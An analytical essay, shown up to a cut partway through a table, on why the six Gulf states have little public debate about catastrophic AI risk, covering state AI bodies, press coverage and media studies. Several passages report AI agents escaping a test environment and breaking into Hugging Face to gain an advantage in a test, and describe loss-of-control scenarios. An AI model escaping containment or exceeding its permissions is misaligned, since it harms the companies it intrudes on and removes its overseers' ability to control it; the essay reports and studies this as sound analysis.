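# Why the Gulf states have little public debate about catastrophic AI risk

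## The question, the six states and what counts as public debate

The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. All six are monarchies with economies built on oil and gas, and their rulers hope that artificial intelligence will partly replace those industries. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest the states' surplus income, manage over $5 trillion, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute (Alexander, 2026). Abu Dhabi, the emirate at the centre of the UAE's finances, plans a single data-centre campus of 5 gigawatts, while the whole region had about 1 gigawatt installed or under construction at the end of 2024.

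Few people in these countries argue in public over whether such programmes could end in disaster. That argument has become prominent in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. Gulf newspapers reported some of it in September 2026, when researchers from the American company Anthropic said that AI could kill everyone. The lack of debate in the Gulf is therefore less complete than it looks from outside, and it could have several causes.

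### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This could happen by accident, through misuse (such as someone using a model to make a weapon) or through loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could end humanity.

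An incident in July 2026 shows what the beginning of loss of control might look like. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps with limited supervision. *Lemondott az Anthropic egyik kutatója, szerinte felelőtlenül folyik a mesterségesintelligencia-fejlesztés* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, briefly reports that a model got out of its isolated test environment onto the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 444, it did no damage. The model acted against the wishes of those running it, which meets the first half of the definition, but people could still step in, so this was not loss of control in the full sense.

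A columnist in the Saudi daily Okaz described one way the second half could come about, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي... من يملك زر الإيقاف؟* ("Artificial intelligence... who holds the off switch?"). A very efficient system with wide permissions pursues a badly specified goal, and no overseer can halt it. The system does not have to hate anyone; it is enough that the calculation behind its behaviour leaves out human safety. Anthropic had described another route in June 2026, saying that the risk of people losing control of AI systems could rise if those systems become able to build their own successors. The Greek site Newsbomb relayed that passage in *«Πάνω από 10% πιθανότητα η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα»*.

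Experts dispute how likely any of this is. Whoever is right, it is puzzling that the Gulf states have so little public debate about it, because people often argue about disputed risks, and citizens could disagree with a government that thinks the danger is remote.

### Who runs AI in the Gulf

A domestic debate would have to be about somebody's programme. These are the main candidates as of late 2026.

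| Body | Owner | Role |
|---|---|---|
| SDAIA, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority | Saudi state; the crown prince chairs its board | Runs the kingdom's AI policy, as regulator and operator |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund (the sovereign wealth fund) 51%, Saudi Aramco (the national oil company) 49% | Data centres, cloud computing, the Arabic language model ALLaM, AI products for firms and ministries |
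| G42, Abu Dhabi | Mubadala, a state investment company, is a part-owner; Microsoft is an investor | Data centres, language models, applications |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government, through its Advanced Technology Research Council | Research, including the Falcon and Noor language models |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), Abu Dhabi | State foundation of 2019 | Graduate teaching and research |
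| Qai, Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority (the sovereign wealth fund) | Develops, operates and invests in AI systems and infrastructure |

The people who promote AI in these countries are very often the ones who supervise it. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, published by the Riyadh research institute Rasanah, describes SDAIA as both a regulatory and an operational hub. SDAIA's president notes in Okaz's *رئيس «سدايا»: «2026 عام الذكاء الاصطناعي» يعكس رؤية ولي العهد* that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is its chairman. Humain took over ALLaM from SDAIA, and Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain only in November 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed G42 in 2018, so a newspaper columnist who called G42's plans reckless would be criticising a senior member of the ruling family.

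Qatar followed later with Qai, which Warner (2025), in *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE*, presented as the country's rival to Humain and G42, with a first public deal worth $20 billion. Qai also has a research partnership with a university that covers trust in AI, among other topics, according to Zawya's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University and Qai to advance AI research*. The UAE has announced another public body, according to Zawya's *UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority*.

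The other three states have smaller programmes. Kuwait has resources similar to its neighbours' but had no national AI strategy until 2024, and Alexander attributes the lag partly to a lack of interest among its leaders. Rasanah calls Oman's approach more cautious and focused on skills, with about $156 million invested between 2021 and 2024. Amazon opened the region's first very large cloud data centre in Bahrain in 2019. The six states have no common AI policy, so the lack of public debate may well have different causes from state to state.

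### Three kinds of coverage

The claim that the Gulf does not discuss catastrophic AI risk runs together things that ought to be kept apart.

Imported coverage is news in Gulf media that reports or translates a warning made abroad. Gulf readers do encounter the idea of human extinction from AI in this coverage. For example, Emarat Al Youm's *باحث شهير* (2026) is an Emirati news item whose headline translates as "Famous researcher: AI may cause the extinction of the 'human race' within 10 years". The researcher is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance above 10%.

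General commentary is opinion in which writers in Gulf media discuss AI risk to the world without judging a Gulf programme. The Okaz column about the off switch belongs here. Its author calls for independent oversight and verifiable tests, and demands to know who gave a handful of companies the right to decide how much risk humanity bears. He names Anthropic and OpenAI. In *هل سيقضي الذكاء الاصطناعي على البشرية؟* ("Will AI wipe out humanity?"), another Okaz contributor grants that future dangers deserve study but worries more that people will gradually stop thinking and choosing for themselves. The magazine Al Majalla used almost the same question as a headline, *هل يقضي الذكاء الاصطناعي على البشر؟*.

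Domestic contest is public argument over whether a Gulf government's or company's own AI plans are too dangerous. A hypothetical headline would be "Is Humain building too fast to be safe?", but real examples are hard to find in Gulf newspapers. The American site Tech Policy Press published the closest example, Toukan's (2025) *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*. Toukan harshly criticises the Gulf's own programmes, but her concern is surveillance and repression, not catastrophic risk.

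Two kinds of article are easy to mistake for domestic debate. The first is official news about risk. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026), for example, announces a government measure. The second is the opinion piece that discusses a local programme without disputing it. In *عندما يصبح الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد زميلك في العمل* ("When the AI assistant becomes your colleague at work"), a writer in the Dubai daily Al Bayan credits the UAE with preparing a new generation to work alongside AI while keeping moral judgement in human hands.

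The claim that the Gulf states are silent on catastrophic AI risk is therefore wrong for imported coverage and general commentary, at least from September 2026 on, but so far it seems to hold for domestic disputes over the issue.

### Six explanations

Several causes could be at work together. Most of them would result in an absence of domestic dispute, so that absence alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires asking what else would be true if each explanation were right.

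Most outsiders attribute the lack of debate to press control. In a state-aligned press, a government or ruling family owns, funds, licenses or steers the media so that they do not oppose its main policies. Editors there may never receive an order, because self-censorship, leaving something unsaid for fear of the consequences, can be enough. If press control is the cause, writers should criticise foreign AI programmes much more freely than domestic ones. The Okaz columnist fits this pattern well. He criticises American companies and President Trump, who had called fears about AI a hoax, but names no Saudi institution. Press control does not explain why critics who publish outside the Gulf, such as Toukan, also make no case about extinction or loss of control, since they have no Gulf editor to fear. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council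 in Washington, criticises the UAE for ethics principles without enforcement and for leaving little room for public deliberation, but it makes no such case either. Freer newspapers might therefore publish more debate about surveillance and still very little about catastrophe.

A second possible explanation is that there are no independent groups, such as unions, campaign groups, opposition parties or outspoken academics, with a reason to take the subject up. Theorists of the rentier state, which lives on income from abroad and distributes it to citizens instead of relying on their taxes, would expect such groups to be weak, and Ray and colleagues put the expatriate share of the UAE's population at 89%. If this explanation is right, there should be no campaign even where speech is freer, as in Kuwait. Kuwait is an imperfect test, though, because its domestic AI programme is so small that its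 citizens have less to object to. They do have money at stake, since the Kuwait Investment Authority joined a $30 billion global AI infrastructure fund with Microsoft and BlackRock. If Kuwaitis campaigned over that investment on safety grounds, that would be good evidence against the explanation.

Developmental optimism is the state-promoted view that new technology is chiefly a means of national progress and that the main danger is falling behind. Saudi Arabia's cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and SDAIA's president called on everyone in society to take part. In October 2026 the Abu Dhabi daily Al Ittihad published *مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("The dangers of artificial intelligence"), in which Al Kaabi (2026) held that humanity would not have moved one step forward had it met each new development with suspicion. He added that people must keep their eyes open so that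 the reins do not slip from their hands. If this optimism explains the lack of debate, even texts about risk should mostly describe the risk of falling behind. A Saudi citizen could also come to the optimistic view without state promotion. Alexander argues that AI is more clearly a net benefit to the Gulf than to most economies, since it could replace low-skilled foreign labour and its data centres would buy Gulf energy.

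Religious framing would limit debate by shaping the terms in which people discuss AI. Preachers and jurists usually ask what a believer owes to God and to other people when he uses a tool. Islamic doctrine also reserves knowledge of the world's end to God, which may make a percentage chance of extinction an odd subject for a sermon. If this explanation is right, sermons and rulings on AI should dwell on duties and human dignity and leave out extinction. A ruling on whether it is permissible to build a system that nobody can stop would be strong evidence against it. In any case, the two Okaz columnists discuss extinction in secular terms, so any religious habit of speech does not govern the opinion page.

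Another possible explanation is the Gulf's distance from the laboratories. Sengupta, in *Big Tech need not give artificial intelligence a bad name*, wrote in Arab News of technologies emerging from "distant California and Texas". If distance explains the pattern, coverage should arrive in translation and follow Western events as other foreign news does, with a burst after a resignation or a hearing in America and little in between. The Emarat Al Youm item fits this explanation, as it appeared two days after Jacob Coxon, a colleague of Hubinger's, announced his resignation from Anthropic. A burst of concern after a purely local event, such as the opening of a data centre, would not fit.

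The sixth explanation is that the Gulf has had more urgent threats. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against many targets in the region, including American-operated data centres. *King Salman expands Prince Abdulaziz’s role with industry portfolio* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi paper The National, reported that by July the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was forcing Gulf producers to cut oil exports. Sengupta found it strange to be writing about AI while an Iranian proxy threatened the region. If war displaces discussion of AI risk, there should be more of it before the end of February 2026 than after. The September coverage is evidence against a strong version of this explanation, since it appeared while the region was still in turmoil. A war that began in 2026 also cannot explain a silence in 2024.

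### The base-rate objection

The Gulf may not be unusual. Many countries far from the AI laboratories have little debate about AI catastrophe, and their newspapers treated Coxon's resignation much as the Emirati paper Emarat Al Youm did. Hungary's 444 published its report on the same day as Emarat Al Youm. Egypt's Shorouk News covered the story in *باحث من شركة أنثروبيك يستقيل ويحذر من القدرات التدميرية المحتملة للذكاء الاصطناعي*, and Pakistan's The News International followed with *Why AI researchers are suddenly warning about humanity’s future* (2026). The Hungarian and Egyptian articles are only about American companies and their staff. Neither country is in the Gulf, so Gulf media law and Gulf oil income cannot explain what their journalists left out.

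A handful of articles can't establish how common such silence is, but they put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a cause specific to the Gulf to show that it explains something distance doesn't.

Distance from the AI laboratories probably doesn't fully explain the lack of debate, because Gulf investors help fund them. MGX, an investment company that G42 and Mubadala set up and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. In October 2026, MGX's board described the company as one of the largest backers of leading AI firms, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic. An Emirati or Qatari who took Hubinger's estimate seriously would have an obvious reason to ask whether their own government should own part of Anthropic,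 whereas MGX's investment gives an Egyptian no such reason to question theirs.

The best comparison would be with a country that is also far from California and spends heavily on AI, but has a free press and active campaign groups. South Korea may be the closest match. If South Koreans rarely argue over whether their own companies' AI plans could end in catastrophe, distance explains most of the Gulf's lack of debate too. If they argue about it often, something other than distance must explain the difference.

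## Gulf coverage of AI risk from 2023 to 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The centre wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it "can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that it wanted to open up discussion.

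Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction warning and spoke in Abu Dhabi a week later, during a world tour to talk about AI. Such warnings usually reach the Gulf as news from America, but this time a signatory was speaking in front of local reporters. If distance from the laboratories keeps the subject out of Gulf debate, his visit should have brought it in.

### Altman's hour in Abu Dhabi

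Hub71, a government-backed start-up programme, and Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, hosted an event with Sam Altman on 6 June 2023. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's invitation, *A Conversation with Sam Altman* (2023), advertised an hour of audience questions.

*OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), an Associated Press (AP) account published by Euronews, opens with the danger of AI. "We face serious risk. We face existential risk," Altman told the audience. He proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and hoped that "this place can play a real role" in bringing countries together. He did not think AI was that dangerous yet, but said it could become dangerous fast.

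One of the opening speakers was Andrew Jackson, who ran the Inception Institute of AI, a G42 company. He called the UAE's AI sector "a political powerhouse" that would be central to regulating AI worldwide. The event therefore included both an existential warning and a representative of the country's biggest AI group without apparent tension. The criticism of the hosts came from the AP's reporter, who wrote that the UAE tightly controls speech, that rights groups accuse it of spying on activists and journalists, and that G42 owned a calling app reported to be a spying tool for the government. These criticisms all concern repression, and the AP report doesn't mention anyone asking whether G42's own models might one day be hard to control.

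### How Gulf outlets reported the visit

The National's *Sam Altman* (2023) begins with Altman's hope that the region would play a central role in the global conversation about safe AI. The headline repeats his compliment that Abu Dhabi had been talking about AI before it was cool. The reporter quotes the extinction statement in full well down the page, then adds that Altman "tempered those views" in Abu Dhabi, where he described AI systems as tools, not creatures. The article omits his line about existential risk and does not mention G42.

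Altman probably said everything that both reporters attributed to him, but the AP emphasized his warnings and The National emphasized his reassurances. The Emirati paper still reported that Altman had signed a warning about human extinction, that the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, had compared the oversight AI needs to the monitoring of nuclear arms, and that Altman agreed with him.

Trade and business outlets made similar choices. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, lauds UAE’s efforts to develop AI* has the praise in its headline and the dangers in the line below. Edge Middle East, another trade site, chose a reassuring quotation for its headline, *AI models are ‘tools not creatures’, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. The English edition of Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper, led with company finance in *OpenAI Chief Executive Does Not Plan to Take Company Public*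 (2023). Altman's startling reason for staying private was that once OpenAI had developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the company would probably make decisions that investors would find very strange. Dubai Protocol's *Maktoum bin Mohammed meets with CEO of company behind ChatGPT* (2023), the official account of his meeting that day with Dubai's first deputy ruler, is about partnerships and digital government.

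Reliance on news agencies and a lack of hard news partly explain these headlines, so they are not clear evidence of press control. Gulf Business' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is staying private so it can make ‘strange’ decisions* (2023) has the same financial angle as Asharq Al-Awsat, and its text came from Bloomberg, an American agency. Eleven days before the Abu Dhabi event, the Dubai daily Khaleej Times had also reprinted a story by the French agency AFP about Altman's visit to Paris, *OpenAI chief seeks to calm fears on job losses* (2023). Gulf editors who print agency copy adopt the agency's choice of subject. Altman's Middle East tour also produced little hard news. The regional newsletter Middle East AI News reported in *Sam Altman's Middle East tour* (2023) that he signed no deals, confirmed no partnerships and raised no ideas he hadn't raised before. He did not visit Saudi Arabia, so Saudi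 papers had less reason to cover the tour closely.

All of these reports are in English, so they are a poor guide to what Arabic readers learned about the visit.

In February 2024 Altman spoke to a Gulf audience again, by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai, in conversation with Al Olama. The AP's story, published by Scripps News as *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make AI dangerous*, focused on the dangers that kept him awake at night. *AI poised to change world like mobile phones did* (2024), in the Abu Dhabi paper The National, included Al Olama's joke about raising $7 trillion. *Sam Altman* (2024), in the business publication The Circuit, combined the two approaches. Its headline reported Altman's suggestion that the UAE could lead the formation of a global AI watchdog, and its text quoted him asking what safety measures should come before anyone deploys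 a superintelligence.

Altman's warnings came with a flattering role for his hosts as leaders of an AI watchdog. A government that hopes for that role has good reason to let people talk about the dangers the watchdog would monitor. This matters for explaining the silence, because a country can be optimistic about development without denying existential risk, and can treat the risk as another field in which to lead.

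### Four attempts to measure the coverage

A handful of reports on one speaker can't establish what Gulf media usually print about AI. The standard way to find out is content analysis, in which researchers collect articles or headlines, sort them into categories and count them. Four such studies are relevant to the Gulf. *Framing of AI in Emirati news website* (Al Attar and Al Faisal) examined the sites of two Emirati dailies. *AI Discourse Dynamics in Arabic Media* (Alasmari, 2024) analysed Saudi headlines. *News, Society, and Democracy* (2025), a paper for the International Sociological Association, compared four outlets that broadcast or publish across the Arab world. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared Al Jazeera English with an American and a Singaporean broadcaster.

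| Study | Outlets | Period | Sample | What the researchers coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Attar and Al Faisal | Al Ittihad (Abu Dhabi), Al Bayan (Dubai) | First coverage of AI to the end of 2022 | 336 items: 203 and 133 | Topics, tone, sources, frames, risks, benefits |
| Alasmari | Okaz, Al Eqtisadiah, Asharq Al-Awsat, Al Watan | 2023 | 163 headlines: 56, 42, 33 and 32 | Modes of persuasion, figures of speech |
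| *News, Society, and Democracy* | Al Jazeera, BBC Arabic, CNBC Arabic, DW Arabic | 30 April to 30 October 2023 | No figure in the abstract | Topics, frames, sources |
| Al-Zoubi and colleagues | Al Jazeera English, CNN, CNA | Before October 2024 | 44 stories: 10, 19 and 15 | Frames and tone, in stories about AI in journalism |

A frame is the angle, such as economic opportunity or ethical danger, from which a journalist presents a subject. An episodic frame presents a single event, for example a police force adopting a new system, while a thematic frame presents the wider issue.

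### Emirati news sites up to 2022

Al Attar and Al Faisal counted every item from the early years, when there were few. For the later, busier years they used a constructed week, a sample made up of days spread over a longer period. About 66% of the items were positive about AI, 31% mixed good and bad, and under 3% were negative. About 78% covered domestic subjects, especially the Emirati government's use of AI. International items often covered the rivalry between the United States and China.

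Tone varied by newspaper. Positive items dominated in Al Ittihad, which the researchers call the state's official newspaper, but mixed items outnumbered positive ones in Dubai's Al Bayan. Al Bayan also gave more attention to risks, although it published no wholly negative items.

The researchers also sorted the risks by type. In Al Bayan, misuse of AI came first, followed by breaches of privacy, job losses, bias and technical shortcomings. Al Ittihad's largest category was unforeseen risks, but the examples were tension between competing states and future harm to children rather than catastrophe. Another of its categories was the unbridled speed of AI development, which the researchers describe as a concern that people and institutions would have to improve their skills to keep up. They found that both sites presented risks to raise awareness and urge people to keep pace, not to frighten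 readers.

This is the best evidence from these years for developmental optimism, because the optimism appears in the coverage of risk itself. A reader worried about fast progress would learn that the remedy was training. The researchers, who run the media department and the media programme at a college in the UAE, seem to share this outlook. They write that the media's role in the country is to spread awareness of AI's importance in line with the state's strategy, and they attribute the positive coverage to that role. Their names for the dominant frames also follow official policy closely. They call the frame "precedence and leadership" in 2019, the year the cabinet approved the national AI strategy, and "development and competition" in 2020.

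The researchers also conclude that relying on official sources makes coverage more positive. That is plausible, and ministers and officials were the leading sources on both sites, but the statistics don't establish it. The researchers used a one-sample t-test, which checks whether the average of a single set of scores differs from a fixed number, here zero. To show a link between sources and tone, they would have needed to compare articles that rely on officials with articles that don't.

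Al Attar and Al Faisal point out that an earlier study of American newspapers, by Chuan and colleagues, also found that benefits were covered more often than risks. The serious limitation of Al Attar and Al Faisal's study is that its sample stops at the end of 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT and five months before the extinction statement, so it doesn't cover how either newspaper handled the warnings of 2023.

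### Saudi headlines in 2023

Alasmari's study covers the right year and the right language. He searched the sites of four newspapers for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "AI", and classified each headline by its main mode of persuasion. Logic was the main appeal in 54% of headlines, emotion in 34.4% and authority in 11.6%. He also counted figures of speech. His table lists metaphor in 68 headlines, irony in 45, parallelism in 24, overstatement in 17 and rhetorical questions in 9. One paragraph of his text gives 83 for metaphor and 5 for irony instead, so these counts should be treated with some caution. A second researcher checked the coding, but Alasmari does not report how often the two agreed.

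None of this measures whether Saudi newspapers presented AI as dangerous. Alasmari links the appeals to logic with promoting AI's benefits and building trust, but one of his examples is a headline announcing that AI will eliminate 80% of jobs.

The headlines he prints as illustrations are more useful than the percentages. Three of about two dozen are about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and warned of the technology's dangers. In one, the "godfather of artificial intelligence" pleads, "It will surpass us and dominate". Another reports that he left Google and ends with a warning to beware because AI is scary. Another headline reports that the White House was discussing AI's risks with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. So in 2023, more than three years before the warnings of September 2026, Saudi readers of Arabic encountered the idea of losing control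 to machines, stated in plain words.

Gulf readers encountered AI risk through imported coverage. Only one of the headlines Alasmari reproduces has a Saudi setting, the Jeddah Book Fair, where experts wondered whether AI could write a children's book. None concerns a Saudi AI programme. However, Alasmari chose the headlines to illustrate figures of speech, so they are little evidence of how common each kind of story was.

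### Al Jazeera and its foreign competitors

Comparisons with media from outside the Gulf help show which habits are local. *News, Society, and Democracy* covers a period that includes Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and Altman's visit. Al Jazeera, which is based in Qatar, used positive frames the most, such as economic and social progress or AI as a personal assistant. The leading negative frames, ethical considerations and fear that AI would replace humans, appeared mainly on BBC Arabic. Al Jazeera and CNBC Arabic relied most on industry and business sources, while the BBC and DW drew the most on AI scientists and research institutions.

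That difference in sources could explain a good deal, because most of the prominent extinction warnings of 2023 came from scientists and heads of AI laboratories, and an outlet that mostly interviews companies about their products will rarely hear them. However, all four outlets, including the two European broadcasters, used episodic frames, which focus on single events, more often than thematic frames, which focus on the wider issue. This preference is common in news, and Gulf press law can't explain it at the BBC.

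Al-Zoubi and colleagues found a similar division in coverage of a much narrower subject, the use of AI in journalism. Al Jazeera English mostly framed it in terms of economic development and competitiveness, in a neutral tone. CNN focused more on ethics and values and was more often negative. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, matched Al Jazeera in both framing and tone. Singapore has no oil income and no Gulf ruling family, so this slightly supports the objection that the Gulf is not unusual. The support is very weak because the sample included only ten stories from Al Jazeera English. If a quarter of an outlet's stories had a certain theme, a random sample of ten would miss it about 6% of the time.

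### A category that hardly existed

Al Attar and Al Faisal report no risk category for extinction or loss of control, so an article about either would have gone under unforeseen risks or "other". Alasmari did not classify headlines by subject, so he listed the one about machines dominating humanity as an example of parallelism, because its verbs were balanced. The abstract of *News, Society, and Democracy* lists frames including disinformation, surveillance and political participation, but none about catastrophe.

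Al-Zoubi and colleagues are a partial exception, because their scheme may have had a category for loss of control. They adopted a classification by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, whose standard list of frames for science news includes one for runaway technology, usually called Pandora's box. Their published summary does not report any stories in that category, but they studied articles about chatbots in newsrooms, which are unlikely to discuss loss of control.

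These studies do not prove that Gulf media ignored catastrophic AI risk, because none of the researchers looked for it. Two media scholars in the UAE listed AI's dangers without giving extinction its own category, which is some evidence of how the researchers themselves saw those dangers. But many scholars in Europe and America would have drawn up much the same list in 2022.

### Warnings on the opinion page

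The clearest counterexample to a general silence is an opinion article that The National published in Abu Dhabi on 26 October 2024. In *We are at the make-or-break moment on AI regulation*, Michael Wade, a professor at the business school IMD, argues that AI could soon "act beyond human control". He writes that systems that surpass human intelligence and decide for themselves could gain control of physical infrastructure, including energy networks and even nuclear arsenals. The month before, he had launched an AI Safety Clock, which stood at 29 minutes to midnight. He wants an international framework like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, and a kill-switch for shutting down systems that begin to behave dangerously.

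Wade also covers more familiar topics, from job losses to deepfakes. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about uncontrolled AI, with some expecting it within years and others thinking it will never happen. Even so, his article describes loss of control in the full sense, and at length, in a state-aligned newspaper almost two years before the burst of coverage in 2026.

Wade opens his column with Al Olama, the minister, who had urged governments at a World Economic Forum meeting to regulate AI before it got out of hand. Wade takes this as a stark warning that AI could spiral out of control. Al Olama may have meant something milder, since he was comparing AI to social media, whose harms governments were tackling two decades late. Either way, a columnist takes little risk by opening with a minister he agrees with.

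Wade holds OpenAI and Google responsible, and he regrets the veto of an AI safety bill in California as a political failure. He doesn't discuss any Gulf developer. His chair is named after Tonomus, the technology company of Neom, the Saudi city-building project. DW's *Gulf states spending big on AI* (2023) described Neom as a future user of all kinds of AI. If AI in control of power grids is among the most alarming dangers, a planned city run on AI is an obvious example to examine. Wade may not have meant to spare a sponsor, and a short article can't cover everything. But the article is general commentary and doesn't take up questions that would be contested within the Gulf.

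Foreign critics of the Gulf were not raising catastrophic risk either. DW's article, published the day after Altman's talk in Abu Dhabi, mentioned the extinction warnings in a caption but reported that digital rights activists were not seriously worried about robots killing everyone and were more concerned about surveillance, propaganda and bias. A Gulf journalist who wanted to question a local programme on grounds of catastrophic risk would have found few foreign campaigners to quote.

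### How far "nearly absent" fits

Gulf newspapers did carry imported coverage, so the phrase "nearly absent" is wrong for it. Okaz and its competitors put Hinton's fears in their headlines in 2023, and The National printed the extinction statement in full within about a week of its release. Nobody has counted the general commentary, so the phrase may or may not be right for that. One article by a foreign professor proves that an Emirati newspaper would publish such a warning, but it doesn't show that the newspaper did so often.

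The description "nearly absent" fits everything known about domestic dispute over AI risk in these years. None of the reports on Altman, the printed Saudi headlines or Wade's article contains an argument that a Gulf AI programme is too dangerous. I would give this more weight if anyone had searched for such arguments systematically. The only study with a large sample of Gulf articles ends in 2022. Two others cover some or all of 2023, and Al-Zoubi and colleagues submitted theirs in October 2024. There is no count for 2025.

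Comparing Emirati and Jordanian coverage would provide better evidence and would not be hard. Altman spoke in Amman on 5 June 2023, the day before Abu Dhabi, according to Middle East AI News. Jordan shares a language with the UAE but has no counterpart to G42. A researcher could search the Arabic press of both countries that week for "extinction" and "loss of control", and sort the results into imported coverage, general commentary and domestic debate. If Jordanian journalists reported the warning without pursuing it, as The National largely did, Emirati ownership and ambition would be a weaker explanation for the UAE's coverage. If they discussed the danger at length while Emirati papers focused on the compliment, the state's stake in AI would be the more likely cause.

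## The extinction warnings of September 2026 in the Gulf press

The extinction warnings that Gulf readers saw in September 2026 had a stronger basis than those of 2023. Over the summer, AI agents had escaped a test and broken into a real company's systems, and people who built such agents were saying that the next group might do far worse.

### From the July break-in to the call to slow down

Al Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business daily, later published a detailed account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got online by exploiting a flaw in an outside supplier's software, and at Hugging Face they sought confidential information that could help them in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face said an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole intrusion. Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own testing and found breaches they had not known about. In late July more than a thousand employees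 of the large AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development.

Jacob Coxon brought the subject to a mass audience on 8 September, when he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, in India's Free Press Journal, quotes much of the thread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He thought that many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but felt bound to race in case someone less careful got there first. He was hopeful about coordination between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such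 as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts within two days, and Al Eqtisadiah reported over 170 million views by 14 September.

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade in reply to Coxon. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" (the frontier is the most capable models of the day). He wrote that people could easily dismiss the July incident because it had hurt nobody, but that a more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage" if its aims had differed as much from what people wanted. The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes the passage. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised independent evaluators the same access as OpenAI's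 employees. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied, "Dario is right."

### Thirteen articles

Thirteen articles from nine Gulf or Gulf-owned outlets, published between 10 September and 10 October, give a good idea of how writers in the region handled the warnings. They are only a sample, so they can't establish how much the Gulf press published about extinction or how prominently. None comes from Qatar, Oman or Kuwait. The lack of a Kuwaiti article is a particular weakness, because freer speech would be most likely to make a difference there.

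Six of them are news reports or explanatory pieces. Emarat Al Youm published two, and the others appeared in the Dubai daily Al Bayan, on the Abu Dhabi broadcaster Sky News Arabia's business site, in Al Eqtisadiah and in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla. The other seven are opinion pieces. Okaz published two columns, the Saudi news site Sabq published one piece, and the Bahraini daily Akhbar Al Khaleej published one by Fawzia Rashid. Arab News, a Saudi daily in English, published the other three, by Eyad Abu Shakra, Mohamed Chebaro and Sengupta.

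| Article | Language and origin | Page section | Whose warning | Remedy | Gulf programme, company or fund as part of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emarat Al Youm, UAE, 10 Sept | Arabic, follows a BBC report | Lifestyle | Hubinger, Coxon | AI staff ask for tools to pace development | No |
| Emarat Al Youm, UAE, 12 Sept | Arabic, the site's translation, citing Axios | Lifestyle | Amodei | Slower development, outside evaluators, coordination between states | None in Amodei's proposals |
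| Al Bayan, UAE, 13 Sept | Arabic, summary of Amodei's essay | World economy | Amodei | One or two years of slower development, with independent checks | No |
| Abu Shakra, Arab News, Saudi Arabia, about 13 Sept | English, first published in Asharq Al-Awsat | Opinion | Coxon, Hinton | None of his own; welcomes the alarm | No |
| Okaz, Saudi Arabia, 14 Sept | Arabic, original | Opinion | Amodei | Keep the ability to work without AI | No |
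| Chebaro, Arab News, Saudi Arabia, about 16 Sept | English, original | Opinion | Coxon, Amodei | International cooperation on regulation | No |
| Sky News Arabia, UAE, 16 Sept | Arabic | Business | Heads of AI companies | Doubts the call to slow down | None in headline or lead |
| Al Majalla, Saudi-owned, 17 Sept | Arabic, original | Science and technology | Hinton, Amodei, Altman | Slowing down, which Trump opposes | Blames the race itself |
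| Sabq, Saudi Arabia, about 18 Sept | Arabic, original | Opinion | Amodei, Coxon | Slow the race enough to set controls | No |
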